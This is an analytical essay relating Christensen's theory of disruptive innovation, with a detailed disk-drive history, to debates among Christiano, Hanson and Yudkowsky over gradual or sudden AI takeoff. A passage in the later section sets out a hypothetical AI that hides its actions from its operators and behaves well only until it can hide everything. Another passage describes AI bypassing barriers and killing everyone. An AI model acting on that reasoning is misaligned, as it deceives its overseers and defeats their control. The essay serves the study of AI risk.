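# What research on disruptive innovation can and cannot tell us about sudden or gradual AI takeoff

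## The takeoff question and the theory of disruptive innovation

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some researchers and forecasters expect a steady acceleration that people can see coming and that many companies and countries share in. Others expect a single project to leap ahead, leaving the rest of the world little time to react. Much of the evidence that would settle the question does not exist yet, so both camps draw on examples from the history of technology, such as the aeroplane, the nuclear bomb and the computer.

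The field of innovation studies examines how new technologies develop and which firms gain or lose from them. Its most famous theory is disruptive innovation, which Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School developed to explain why successful, well-managed companies lose their markets to newcomers with inferior products. Bower and Christensen introduced the idea to business readers in *Disruptive Technologies* (1995). The theory has since failed several tests. In one of them, *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh re-examined Christensen's own examples.

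### What people mean by takeoff

People who expect a "slow takeoff" often mean different things by it, which led Matthew Barnett to collect about a dozen definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020). Some concern what AI systems can do, and others their effect on the world. For example, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, describes takeoff as AI's passage from a small source of influence to an overwhelming one. The definitions also differ in whether they describe the shape of AI's growth curve, how long takeoff lasts, or how many projects take off together.

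A takeoff's shape is continuous if each new level of capability follows slightly lower levels on the earlier trend, and discontinuous if capability leaps well above that trend. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, whose definition Barnett builds on, measures a leap by how many years it would have taken to gain as much at the past rate. If the best score on some measure has risen by 4 points a year and one new system raises it by 40, that system is a discontinuity of about ten years.

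Whether progress looks discontinuous depends on which past trend one extends. Someone who projected the technological progress of the eighteenth century forward would have badly underestimated the nineteenth. But on a graph of world output over ten thousand years, the same period falls on a single curve that steepens over time. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* treats growth along such a curve as continuous but fast, and uses "discontinuous" only for a sudden jump in AI's capability or in its rate of improvement. A jump in the rate is easy to overlook because capability does not jump at the same time.

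In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the speed of a takeoff by the calendar time between a roughly human-level system and one that vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. He called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Tom Davidson, in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, started from an earlier point, and measured the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the world economy and AI that could automate all of them. Assuming that general, human-level AI arrives by 2100, Davidson gave even odds that this would take less than three years, about a 25 percent chance that it would take less than one year, and about a 10 percent chance that it would take less than three months.

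None of those figures implies a jump. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point on it is close in height to the points around it.

Calling a takeoff "slow" causes confusion. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that people use the word to mean smooth, although a smooth takeoff might well be over sooner. Useful AI that arrives early can start speeding up AI research early, whereas AI that arrives in a jump contributes little to its own development until near the end. The length of a takeoff is also separate from its date, since a takeoff could be decades away and then last a year.

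In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated mainly how many projects would be involved in an AI takeoff. Yudkowsky described a single system that quickly outstrips the world's ability to control it. Hanson expected capability to grow fairly evenly across projects, with none far ahead, but he still argued that machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) opens by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration distributed more widely. This contrast combines how abrupt progress is with how concentrated it is, but the two can vary independently. One group could pull ahead through steady progress, and many groups could jump at once if they all learned the same technique at about the same time.

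The speed of takeoff affects how people should prepare for it. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, if takeoff is gradual, there will be time to test weaker systems and involve governments, but competition among many parties will shape the outcome and no one will control it. If takeoff is sudden, safety techniques must be ready in advance, with no chance to learn by trial and error, and whoever builds the first such system will have all the control.

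### Christiano's output-doubling test

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), proposed a test for slow takeoff that avoids terms such as "human-level". Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. If the four-year doubling does not come first, takeoff is fast.

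Let Y(t) be world output at time t, and let T be the start of the first year over which output doubles. Takeoff is slow if Y(t + 4) ≥ 2Y(t) for some t no later than T − 4. Without the requirement that the four years end before the one year begins, almost any takeoff would count as slow, because a year in which output doubles always falls within a four-year period in which it at least doubles, unless output has recently shrunk.

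World output now grows by just under 3 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year would require 100 percent. Even a slow takeoff, by this test, therefore means four years of growth at nearly seven times the present rate.

A slow takeoff could also feel abrupt to anyone living through it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works through a case in which AI substitutes perfectly for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, the total is 200 when AI output reaches 100, and 400 a year later, when AI output is 300. That is the first doubling within a year. Over the four years before it, the total goes from 101 to 104, 111, 133 and then 200. This is just short of a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output would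 make up the difference, so the takeoff counts as slow. Yet annual growth over those four years was about 2, 7, 20 and 50 percent, and an economist watching the totals would have had perhaps two or three years of strange figures before the one-year doubling.

Someone who thinks world output will never double in a single year, a position Barnett calls "no takeoff", expects neither outcome. A more important limit is that the test measures an effect of AI, not its capability. If businesses adopt AI slowly, capability can rise smoothly for years while output barely changes, and output may then surge fast enough to fail the test.

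### How disruption works

Christensen's theory likewise relates a steadily improving technology to an outcome that surprises people. Incumbents, the firms already selling in a market, improve their products year after year on the measures their existing customers care about. Christensen (1997), in *The Innovator's Dilemma*, calls the path of such a measure over time a performance trajectory. Intel's microprocessors, for instance, gained about 20 percent a year in speed between 1979 and 1994, and Eli Lilly cut the impurities in its insulin from 50,000 parts per million in 1925 to 10 in 1980. An innovation that keeps a product moving along its trajectory is a sustaining innovation, whether it is a small refinement or a radical new technology. Incumbents tend to lead in sustaining innovations because their customers want them.

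In many industries the product then improves faster than customers can use the improvement, which is called overshoot. King and Baatartogtokh quote an example from Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor: in 1983 people typing on a personal computer often had to stop and let the Intel 286 chip catch up, whereas later processors were far faster than mainstream users needed.

Overshoot leaves a gap at the bottom of the market that an entrant, a firm new to the market, can fill with a disruptive product. Such a product is worse on the main measure but has other merits, such as being smaller, cheaper or easier to use. Mainstream customers do not want it, so the entrant needs a foothold elsewhere. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018), a history of the theory by its originator and others, distinguishes low-end disruptions from new-market ones. In a low-end disruption,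 the entrant takes the least demanding customers of an existing market, as steel minimills and discount retailers did. In a new-market disruption, the entrant sells to people who would otherwise have gone without, as happened with Sony's pocket transistor radio and the early personal computer.

The entrant moves up from its foothold by making sustaining improvements of its own. Customers the incumbent neglected provide demand until the product is good enough for the mainstream. The product need not overtake the incumbent's on the main measure of performance. Where the incumbent has overshot what most customers need, they get little from its remaining lead and begin to choose on size, price or convenience.

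How long the climb takes depends on two growth rates. Suppose mainstream customers need a performance of D, which grows at a rate d each year, and the new product offers S, which is lower but grows at a faster rate s. The product meets the need after

ln(D/S) / ln((1 + s)/(1 + d)) years.

Two smooth curves cross on some date, with no jump in either, and around that date the entrant becomes able to serve a large group of customers.

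According to Christensen, incumbents usually could have built the new product themselves but lacked a reason to. It promised lower margins in a small market, for customers they did not serve, while their best customers were asking for more of the old product. An entrant with few or no customers has fewer competing uses for its money. Incumbents therefore tend to ignore an entrant that opens a new market. When one comes in at the low end, they tend to retreat toward customers who pay better. Each of these decisions can be sensible at the time, which is the dilemma in the book's title.

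### The disk-drive industry

The theory began with makers of hard disk drives, whose history Christensen had already told in a 1993 article, *The Rigid Disk Drive Industry*. A friend had recommended the industry to him because its generations are short, which is also why geneticists study fruit flies. Christensen assembled the specifications of every drive model introduced between 1975 and 1994. Of the 17 firms that made drives in 1976, all but IBM's operation had failed or sold out to another company by 1995. Another 129 firms entered during those years, and 109 of them also failed.

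Disk-drive specifications contradicted Christensen's first hypothesis, that the leading firms could not keep up with the pace of technical change. Thin-film recording heads, for example, were extraordinarily hard to make, but established firms developed them first, with IBM and its rivals each spending more than $100 million. Of some sixty firms that entered between 1982 and 1986, only four tried to start with thin-film heads, and all four failed commercially. The firms that displaced the leaders made smaller, technically simpler drives, largely from standard parts.

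Until the mid-1970s, nearly all disk drives used 14-inch disks and went into mainframe computers. A typical mainframe in 1974 came with about 130 megabytes (MB) of disk capacity, and that figure then grew by 15 percent a year. The capacity of the average new 14-inch drive grew by 22 percent a year, faster than the typical user's demand. Between 1978 and 1980, four entrants, Shugart Associates, Micropolis, Priam and Quantum, introduced 8-inch drives that held 10 to 40 MB. Mainframe makers had no interest in them because they wanted 300 to 400 MB. Minicomputer makers such as Wang and DEC welcomed them and paid more per megabyte for the smaller size, since a 14-inch drive was too big and too expensive for a machine that stood beside a desk.

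Disk capacity in the typical minicomputer then grew by about 25 percent a year, while the 8-inch makers increased the capacity of their drives by more than 40 percent a year. By the formula above, a 40 MB drive of 1980, improving at 40 percent a year, would take about ten years to meet the needs of a typical mainframe, which required 300 MB and 15 percent more each year. Smaller mainframes needed less, and by the mid-1980s 8-inch drives had enough capacity for them and cost less per megabyte than 14-inch drives. Two-thirds of the 14-inch manufacturers never introduced an 8-inch model. The others introduced theirs about two years after the entrants, with drives that performed just as well. None of the 14-inch manufacturers survived in the industry.

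The 8-inch makers soon found themselves in the same position. In 1980 Seagate Technology introduced 5.25-inch drives of 5 and 10 MB, at a time when minicomputer makers were asking for 40 and 60. Christensen compares typical drives of the two sizes as they stood in 1981:

| | 8-inch drive | 5.25-inch drive |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 60 MB | 10 MB |
| Access time | 30 milliseconds | 160 milliseconds |
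| Cost per megabyte | $50 | $200 |
| Price of the drive | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Volume | 566 cubic inches | 150 cubic inches |
| Weight | 21 pounds | 6 pounds |

The 5.25-inch drive was four to six times worse than the 8-inch drive on everything a minicomputer maker cared about. But it was light and compact, and its total price was low enough for a desktop computer. Few people in 1980 could have said whether anyone would want a hard drive on a desk, and Seagate and the other entrants found out by selling to whoever would buy. Over the next decade the capacity of new 5.25-inch drives grew by about 50 percent a year, twice as fast as the capacity desktop users required, and minicomputers and mainframes began to use them too. By 1985 only half of the 8-inch makers had introduced a 5.25-inch model, and the other half never did. Of the four 8-inch pioneers, only Micropolis became a significant maker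 of 5.25-inch drives.

Seagate was itself disrupted by the 3.5-inch drive, which the Scottish entrant Rodime developed in 1984. Seagate's engineers had working prototypes in customers' hands by early 1985. But those customers, IBM among them, wanted 40 and 60 MB for their next desktop machines, and the prototype offered 20 MB at a higher cost. The program manager cut the sales forecast, and the executives cancelled the project. In 1987 Conner Peripherals, a spinoff from Seagate and another drive maker, began shipping 3.5-inch drives, largely for portable computers. It took in $113 million in its first year, nearly all of it from Compaq. Seagate shipped its own 3.5-inch drives in early 1988, the year their capacity caught up with what desktop computers needed. By then the industry had sold nearly $750 million worth of the drives. As late as 1991, almost none of Seagate's 3.5-inch drives had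 gone to makers of portables, and many shipped with frames to fit the slot for a 5.25-inch drive.

The step down to 2.5 inches went differently. An entrant, Prairietek, was first to market in 1989, but Conner had 95 percent of sales by the end of 1990, and Prairietek went bankrupt the following year. Christensen's explanation is that Conner's existing customers made laptops and were moving on to notebooks, so they wanted a smaller, lighter drive, which made the change a sustaining one for Conner. The same drive can therefore be a threat to one company and a routine upgrade for another, depending on who their customers are.

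### Steady improvement, sudden loss

In this account, no disruptive drive pushes the frontier, the best performance reached so far by any system, above its trend. Each new size of drive entered well below the frontier and then improved by tens of percent a year. Even the radical technologies had unspectacular results from a customer's point of view. Thin-film heads took years of work and a great deal of money, and they kept recording density rising at about its historical rate.

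The loss of the market was sudden, most of all for the incumbents. Makers of 8-inch drives had been growing for several years in the minicomputer market, where the incumbents, who made 14-inch drives, sold little. By the time the two kinds of drive competed in the same market, the entrants had volume, low costs and experience. *Case Article—Seagate–Quantum* describes this process as low-end encroachment, in which a new technology seems to pose little threat because it sells to low-end or new customers first.

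Christensen's theory of disruption describes gradual technical progress with an abrupt commercial result, but the term is often used more loosely. Christensen and Raynor warned in 2003 that many readers had come to equate "disruptive" with "breakthrough". In a 2015 Harvard Business Review article, Christensen and his co-authors objected that writers apply the term to any situation in which an industry is shaken up and successful incumbents stumble. Anyone who cites disruption as a precedent for a leap in AI capability is relying on this looser usage.

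### Capability, effects and leadership

The disk-drive case helps distinguish three events that arguments about takeoff often conflate. A capability jump is a leap in performance above its earlier trend, which is what Grace's measure of discontinuity captures. A sudden effect is an abrupt rise in use or impact, and Christiano's test concerns this kind of event because it measures output. A leadership change happens when a new organisation takes the lead, and much of the quarrel between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. In disk drives, leadership changed repeatedly without any capability jump. An AI company that already leads could also produce a large jump, which would extend its lead without changing who leads.

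The marketing scholars Sood and Tellis (2010) made similar distinctions within innovation research. In *Demystifying Disruption*, they objected that Christensen's theory was ambiguous about what is disrupted, and they defined three domains in which disruption can occur independently.

| Event in a takeoff | Domain in Sood and Tellis | Their definition |
|---|---|---|
| Capability jump | Technology disruption | A new technology crosses the performance of the dominant one on the primary measure |
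| Sudden effect | Demand disruption | Products based on the new technology exceed the market share of products based on the dominant one |
| Leadership change | Firm disruption | A firm using the new technology exceeds the market share of the largest firm using the technology that had the highest share |

Technology and demand can diverge, as they did in lighting. Other kinds of lamp had overtaken incandescent bulbs in performance, yet incandescent bulbs still dominated sales when Sood and Tellis wrote. Market leadership can diverge from both. Optel introduced the liquid-crystal display, but Samsung used it to displace the market leaders. And if the largest firm moves to the new technology in time and builds the largest share there too, technology and demand change but the market leader remains the same.

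The parallel is loose in places. A technology disruption happens when a new technology overtakes the old one in performance, which it can do while improving smoothly. Sood and Tellis record whether a technology is worse than the dominant one when it enters (a lower attack) or better (an upper attack). An upper attack looks more like a capability jump, but it is one only if the new technology is also well above the trend of past progress. Demand disruption has no time limit, so a technology that took forty years to win half the market would count.

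Sood and Tellis also define a technology more narrowly than Christensen does. They count two products as different technologies only if they work on different scientific principles, as incandescent and fluorescent lamps do. A 14-inch magnetic disk works on the same principle as an 8-inch one. By this definition, the shrinking drives that Christensen's theory began with were design changes within a single technology, and the fall of the 14-inch drive makers involved no technology disruption.

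## The case for gradual takeoff from the history of innovation

The history of technology offers two arguments for a gradual takeoff. Hanson has argued since his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that innovation consists mostly of small advances, so no single AI project is likely to leap far ahead. In 2018 Christiano argued that inventors usually build a weaker version of a technology before the full one. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as taking over the defense of gradual takeoff from Hanson.

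### A slightly worse version comes first

The argument in Christiano's essay starts from a claim about inventions in general. Let X be anything that people want to build.

1. A slightly worse version of X is usually easier to work out than X itself.
2. Many people are trying to build X.
3. The slightly worse version is almost as valuable as X.
4. Therefore someone will probably build the slightly worse version first.

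The argument also applies to the slightly worse version, which should have a weaker predecessor of its own, and so on back to the present. If X is an AI far more intelligent than people, a continuous series of systems should lead up to it. Christiano adds that an AI just short of that level would raise economic growth and military power nearly as much. He therefore expects AI that can raise growth to perhaps 50 percent a year to come before AI that can raise it to 100 percent, probably by some years.

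*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* explains why the first premise usually holds. Nearly every technology combines many smaller inventions, and engineers can often get a fairly good result with some of them missing. Suppose twenty components each contribute a twentieth of a product's usefulness. A version that lacks one is 95 percent as useful as the finished product, and progress looks smooth even if each component went from useless to working overnight. But if the product does nothing until all twenty components work, the last one brings the whole gain at once.

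Guns improved at a roughly continuous pace, even though individual inventions appeared quickly. The first guns were worse than crossbows. The fifteenth-century arquebus was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it still fired more slowly and much less accurately. Muskets came next, and then rifles.

Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to an otherwise good historical record of gradual progress. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* attributes the jump to the energy in nuclear fuels, which hold about a hundred thousand times as much by mass as chemical ones. No material falls between the most energetic chemical fuel and the least energetic nuclear one. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out that chain reactions alone cannot account for the jump, since older explosives used them too. It finds no obvious counterpart in AI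 to the switch from chemical to nuclear energy. Christiano likewise thinks that there are excellent arguments for expecting a jump for nuclear weapons, and that nobody has offered comparably strong ones for AI.

The third premise turns a claim about capability into a claim about effects. In a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed a passage of the essay that defends this premise with an argument about investment. The argument is that if a company can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that merely transformed the world, and make enormous profits for six months. Christiano also expects the time needed to put AI to use to shrink gradually, with systems of intermediate power taking an intermediate time to spread. Yudkowsky rejects the premise, arguing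 that a design with nearly all the right ideas can have almost no impact.

Christiano considers the difference between chimpanzees and humans the best argument for a fast takeoff. Their brains are biologically similar, yet only humans build power stations, so a slightly worse version of a human seems nearly useless. He answers that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and that the ability to do science was almost an accidental by-product. A quantity that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly when something else happens to affect it. The writer Scott Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department and then opens one. Sales leap, but only because the company had neglected an obvious way to make money. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

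That answer weakens the comparison, but it doesn't show that intelligence improves smoothly when people try to improve it. Christiano's positive evidence has to come from technologies that people did try to improve.

### Crowded fields

Christiano supports the second premise with two generalisations about research. If a goal is worth a lot of money, many people will usually be working on it. And if many people have been making slow, steady progress on a problem, giant jumps are rare and account for a minority of the total improvement. He presents both as typical patterns that have exceptions.

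The Wright brothers' work appears to be an example of discontinuous progress. Within a few years they used a wind tunnel to test wing shapes, built a light enough engine and worked out how to control an aircraft. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* attributes most of this jump to the neglect of heavier-than-air flight. So little of the world's research effort was going into it that a small team could make several of the necessary breakthroughs in quick succession.

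Christiano expects AI research to be heavily funded by the time it matters most. In the debate with Yudkowsky, he guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and that spending would be in the trillions once AI was upending the economy. When a large company takes up a problem that only a few programmers had worked on, performance may jump suddenly even though it rises smoothly with money spent. Christiano thinks this is relevant to DeepMind's success at the board game Go. A similar surge in spending is harder once every competitor is already spending as much as it can.

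One objection is that the prediction depends on how broadly one defines a field. Heavier-than-air flight was uncrowded in 1903, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was less so. If a small group reached advanced AI by an unfamiliar method, a gradualist could say afterwards that AI was crowded but the new method was not. In reply, Christiano defines the field by the task the technology performs. He would be surprised if an uncrowded technology rapidly overtook the best existing one at something people care about a great deal, even something as broad as making money. If gradualists name the task in advance, they cannot excuse a failed prediction by redefining the field afterwards.

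The causation may also run the other way. Fields that offer many small, profitable improvements attract more researchers than fields that offer only a few large discoveries, because ordinary talent is enough to make the small improvements. If so, a crowded field is evidence about the kind of progress available today, but weaker evidence about whether a large discovery remains to be made. To separate the two explanations, Christiano would need to compare progress in fields before and after their funding rose for outside reasons, such as a war, but he makes no such comparison.

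Startups sometimes beat companies with far more money and staff, which seems to contradict the crowded-field claim. Christiano answers that he thinks few startups have made rapid, unpredictable progress toward a particular technical goal, and that those few account for a very small share of technical progress by any measure. This is his impression, and he gives no count. Another participant in the discussion suggested judging by investors' average return on all startups, including failures. An average of 100 percent, when the rest of the economy earned 5 percent, would indicate that large opportunities were going unexploited, while an average of 10 percent would look like ordinary compensation for risk.

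Both answers are consistent with startups displacing large companies. Displacement changes which company leads, and the disk-drive entrants achieved it repeatedly with products well below the frontier. Only a startup that pushed performance far above the existing trend would be evidence against Christiano's view.

He guessed that about 10 percent of the improvement in algorithms for problems people care about comes from big jumps and 90 percent from fairly smooth gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts equally. He understood that in areas such as combinatorial optimisation, which involves finding the best of a vast number of possible arrangements, researchers find a decent algorithm early and then improve it slowly, but he said he did not know the subject deeply. Critics replied that a small share of jumps would not settle whether takeoff will be gradual, because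 a few inventions have far more impact than the rest. They added that investors in the horse economy could have used the same reasoning just before the car.

### New ideas usually start out worse

Christiano responds to the example of the car by saying that many bad cars came before good ones. He accepts that new technologies replace old ones and often improve faster, but he thinks a new idea usually starts out worse than the existing method and takes work to catch up. His examples are solar power, digital computers, deep learning and early cars. On a graph, the old and new technologies appear as two continuous curves that cross, and observers usually have plenty of data before they do.

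The same picture underlies Christensen's theory, and Sood and Tellis would call each of these cases a lower attack. Christiano and Christensen differ about how people respond to such an attack. In Christensen's account, incumbents may know about the new product but not pursue it because their customers do not want it. Christiano thinks this happens mainly in small areas, where nobody pays attention until the new method is ahead. In large areas, he says, people begin investing heavily well before the new method overtakes the old one. The disk-drive makers fit Christensen's description better, although their industry was tiny compared with the sums Christiano has in mind for AI.

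The amount of warning depends on the slopes of the curves. Suppose a new method starts at a tenth of the old one's performance, and the old one improves by 10 percent a year. If the new method improves by 60 percent a year, it catches up in about six years, according to the formula for disruptive products. If it improves tenfold each year, it catches up in about one year. Both cases are continuous and fit the claim that new ideas start out worse, but only the first leaves much time to react.

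Something similar happens when AI takes over work from people. Christiano expects total growth to speed up fairly rapidly around the point where AI contributes as much as people do, as in the earlier example of AI output that triples every year. He estimated that AI's impact would then take about a year to double, rather than weeks.

He also names conditions under which progress may not be gradual. Some technologies have such a large fixed cost that no cheap, weak version is possible, and they may be far better than their predecessors as soon as they work at all. He also says a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse or are unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day start doing so.

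### Christiano's stated odds

Christiano considers it plausible that takeoff will be fast, meaning that world output doubles in one year with no four-year doubling before it. In late 2021 he put the chance of this at about 30 percent, and the chance of the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines at perhaps 10 to 20 percent.

In the same exchange, Christiano said he had chosen a threshold more abrupt than any plausible precedent. Another participant pointed to two comparable cases in a series of estimates of past world output. In both, around the spread of agriculture, output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano conceded the point, though he doubted the figures. The series relies on population estimates and assumes that output per person hardly changed, so it is weak evidence for either side.

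In 2023 Christiano tried to draw evidence from AI's revenue. On the gradualist view, general AI systems should be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the opposing view they earn less, and he represented "less" as a range from $10 million, roughly what ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion. That range covers six factors of ten. If someone who expects a fast takeoff spreads their probability evenly over those factors, then each one that revenue passes without a takeoff removes a sixth of it. At revenue of R dollars a year, the odds of a slow takeoff have been multiplied by

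6 / (6 − log₁₀(R / 10⁷)).

Christiano guessed that revenue from large, general deep-learning systems would be around $1 billion in 2023, which gives a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion the factor would be 3.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that Christiano had made up this forecast for his opponents. Someone can expect a sudden takeoff from a future kind of AI without having a particular view about how much today's kind will earn. Byrnes also thought it had long been obvious that AI could earn a billion dollars, since the translation industry alone was worth many times that. Christiano replied that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must believe that weaker AI will stop short of transforming the world, and so should give some account of where it will stop. He is right about what expecting a fast takeoff implies, but the factor of 1.5 depends entirely on the even spread. A person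 who had expected weaker AI to level off between $1 trillion and $10 trillion would learn almost nothing from the first $100 billion.

### Hanson on lumpiness

Hanson calls progress lumpy if it comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones. If AI progress is very lumpy, a team that makes a large advance could jump far ahead of the others. Hanson doesn't expect it to be that lumpy, so he expects the teams to stay fairly close together.

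According to Robin Hanson, research on innovation in general finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, with a few bigger ones now and then. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he gives the example of locomotives since about 1800. A graph of the best locomotive's speed or energy efficiency at each date is not perfectly smooth, but the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total gain. Hanson adds that a big idea usually needs many small, complementary ones before it works, which spreads its effect over time.

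Hanson expects intelligence to follow the same pattern because he thinks it consists of many tools, none of them fully general. He reads the research on human origins as showing that language and culture came from several modest changes to the brain rather than a new architecture. Evidence of an important architectural difference between human brains and those of other primates would shift his view, as would examples of single innovations that greatly improved a whole system. When Yudkowsky cited the Go program AlphaGo Zero as such an innovation, Hanson compared it to one large earthquake, which should hardly change anyone's estimate of the distribution of earthquake sizes, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

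Lumpiness also affects how much warning people get. If AI is on average two centuries away and depends on a single discovery, Hanson says, it has about a 1 in 200 chance of arriving next year, which is high enough to justify preparing now. If AI instead requires many small steps, he says, it might take 10 percent more or less time than expected, but it is very unlikely to arrive next year.

A simple model reproduces these figures. If AI requires k advances in sequence, each with the same constant chance of arriving per year once work on it begins, and the average total time is T, then the standard deviation of the arrival time is T/√k. If T is 200 years, the standard deviation is 200 years with one advance and 20 years, or 10 percent of T, with a hundred.

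The model assumes that research continues at a constant pace. If research accelerates, a hundred small steps can happen quickly. In 2019, Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, based on his estimates of how much progress remained and how fast research was moving. That forecast looks much less plausible now, but it could be far off even if AI progress is no lumpier than he thinks.

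### The citation evidence

Hanson's most concrete evidence comes from how often researchers cite one another's papers. If larger advances attract more citations, a field with lumpier progress should have more unequal citation counts. A 2018 article in *Science* reported that this inequality is nearly the same across most disciplines, after adjusting for how much each discipline cites.

To make that allowance, one divides a paper's citations, c, by the average for papers in the same discipline and year, c₀. A paper with 100 citations in a field that averages 20 then scores 5, as does a paper with 20 citations in a field that averages 4. In most disciplines, the score c/c₀ has the same roughly lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm roughly follows a bell curve.

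The width of that bell curve, σ, measures the lumpiness. If σ were 1, the most-cited 1 percent of papers would receive about 9 percent of all citations and the top 10 percent about 39 percent, so citations would be far from equal, but no handful of papers would dominate. If σ were 2, the top 1 percent would receive about 37 percent.

In 2018 Hanson proposed applying this measure to AI. If computer science, AI or machine learning is much lumpier than other research, its citations should be unusually unequal. He thought there was enough data to run the test even if only machine learning had become lumpy, and only in the previous five years. He expected its citations to be about as unequal as those of most other fields.

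Hanson soon added that the test could mislead if citations depend on an advance's rank within its field instead of its size. Two fields might each have five advances, with sizes of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in one and 1, 2, 3, 4 and 500 in the other. If researchers give most of their citations to the best paper, somewhat fewer to the second best, and so on, both fields will show the same citation pattern, although one advance accounts for nearly all the progress in the second. Hanson thought it would be surprising if citations worked this way, but by 2019 he allowed that lumpiness might vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense" that citations do not measure.

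The *Science* article gives a further reason for caution. In its model, a paper's chance of gaining citations rises with the number it already has, falls as it ages, and depends on its own appeal. If most of the inequality comes from existing citations attracting more, the shared curve may reflect how researchers everywhere cite papers, and be a poor measure of the size of their discoveries.

Even a perfect measure of each idea's size would leave out how ideas combine. One reader of Hanson's proposal pointed out that many small improvements went into the first nuclear bomb, and that none of them produced any explosive yield on its own. Together they raised the yield from zero to about 20 kilotons. Citations to that work could have been spread quite evenly over dozens of papers. Hanson suggested that data on patent values might be more directly relevant, since a patent's value is closer to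 the worth of an advance than a citation is. But patents also divide an invention into parts, so they would have the same problem.

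## The case for discontinuous takeoff from the history of innovation

Yudkowsky thinks that many technologies resemble the first nuclear bomb, which produced no explosion until all its parts were in place. In September 2021 he wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay, and the two then debated it. His central objection in Yudkowsky and Christiano is that a precursor can contain 95 percent of a technology's ideas and have less than 10 percent of its impact.

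Yudkowsky expects AI to be unlike other technologies and regards the evolution of human intelligence as its nearest precedent. He does not infer a jump in AI from how often other technologies have jumped. He uses the history of invention mainly to argue that assuming smooth progress by default is unjustified.

### Precursors without impact

Christiano's argument assumes that a slightly worse technology is almost as valuable as a better one. Yudkowsky splits this into two assumptions, one about how technology turns into ability and one about how ability turns into effects on the world, and he thinks both can fail.

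A system with 19 of 20 critical insights is not necessarily 95 percent as capable as one with all 20. Yudkowsky's example from AI is the Go program AlphaGo, which he says added little to existing techniques but broke the trend in playing strength.

Even if an AI's ability rises smoothly, the effects may be sudden. Suppose an AI has aims that its operators would object to. If it can hide only 95 percent of what it is doing, it has a strong reason to behave well, because the operators would notice the rest. Once it can hide everything, that reason disappears, so a small gain in ability produces a complete change in behaviour.

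Regulation can also keep a capable technology from having much effect. Yudkowsky says that people can already design a vaccine in a day and the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. He therefore expects world output to stay near its trend until some AI is powerful enough to bypass such barriers, at which point he thinks it would kill everyone almost at once. Christiano and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra reply that housing and medicine are poor examples (Yudkowsky and Christiano). They expect early AI to most affect less regulated work, such as manufacturing, logistics and the design of computer hardware. If they are right, regulation would not stop weaker AI from affecting the economy, but their reply doesn't address whether AI's abilities could jump.

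Yudkowsky accepts that every invention has precursors, but he denies that they must arrive years in advance. An hour before the first nuclear pile could sustain a chain reaction, there was a pile that almost could. He and Christiano agree that an AI able to improve itself far beyond human level in two hours would come after one that needed two years. They disagree about whether the gap between the two would be longer than two years.

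Christiano guesses that the time an AI would need for the task halves each year. Two years is 8,760 times as long as two hours, or about 13 halvings. If he is right, a system that needs two years would appear about 13 years before one that needs two hours, and would finish long before the faster system arrived. Yudkowsky instead suspects that systems below some threshold would never finish, but that systems soon after it would finish quickly.

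### Aircraft, nuclear piles, Bitcoin and Amazon

Yudkowsky's historical examples show different kinds of event:

| Example | Capability jump | Sudden effect | Leadership change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer | Yes, in powered flight | No | Only within a tiny field |
| First nuclear pile | Yes, in sustaining a reaction | No | No |
| Atomic bomb | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bitcoin | Yes, in running a currency with no central authority | No | No |
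| Amazon | No | No | Yes |
| Humans and chimpanzees | Disputed | Yes, by evolutionary standards | Yes |

The Wright brothers built prototypes before the Flyer, but Yudkowsky points out that these were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower. Christiano answers that the aeroplane had to get much better before it was important. He thinks this is closely related to why so few people were working on it, and that aviation became more like an ordinary industry as it improved. In a later conversation with both men, Cotra explains that Christiano expects smooth progress only on measures that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. Hardly anyone was trying to improve how high a machine could fly, so a jump in that measure does not surprise him.

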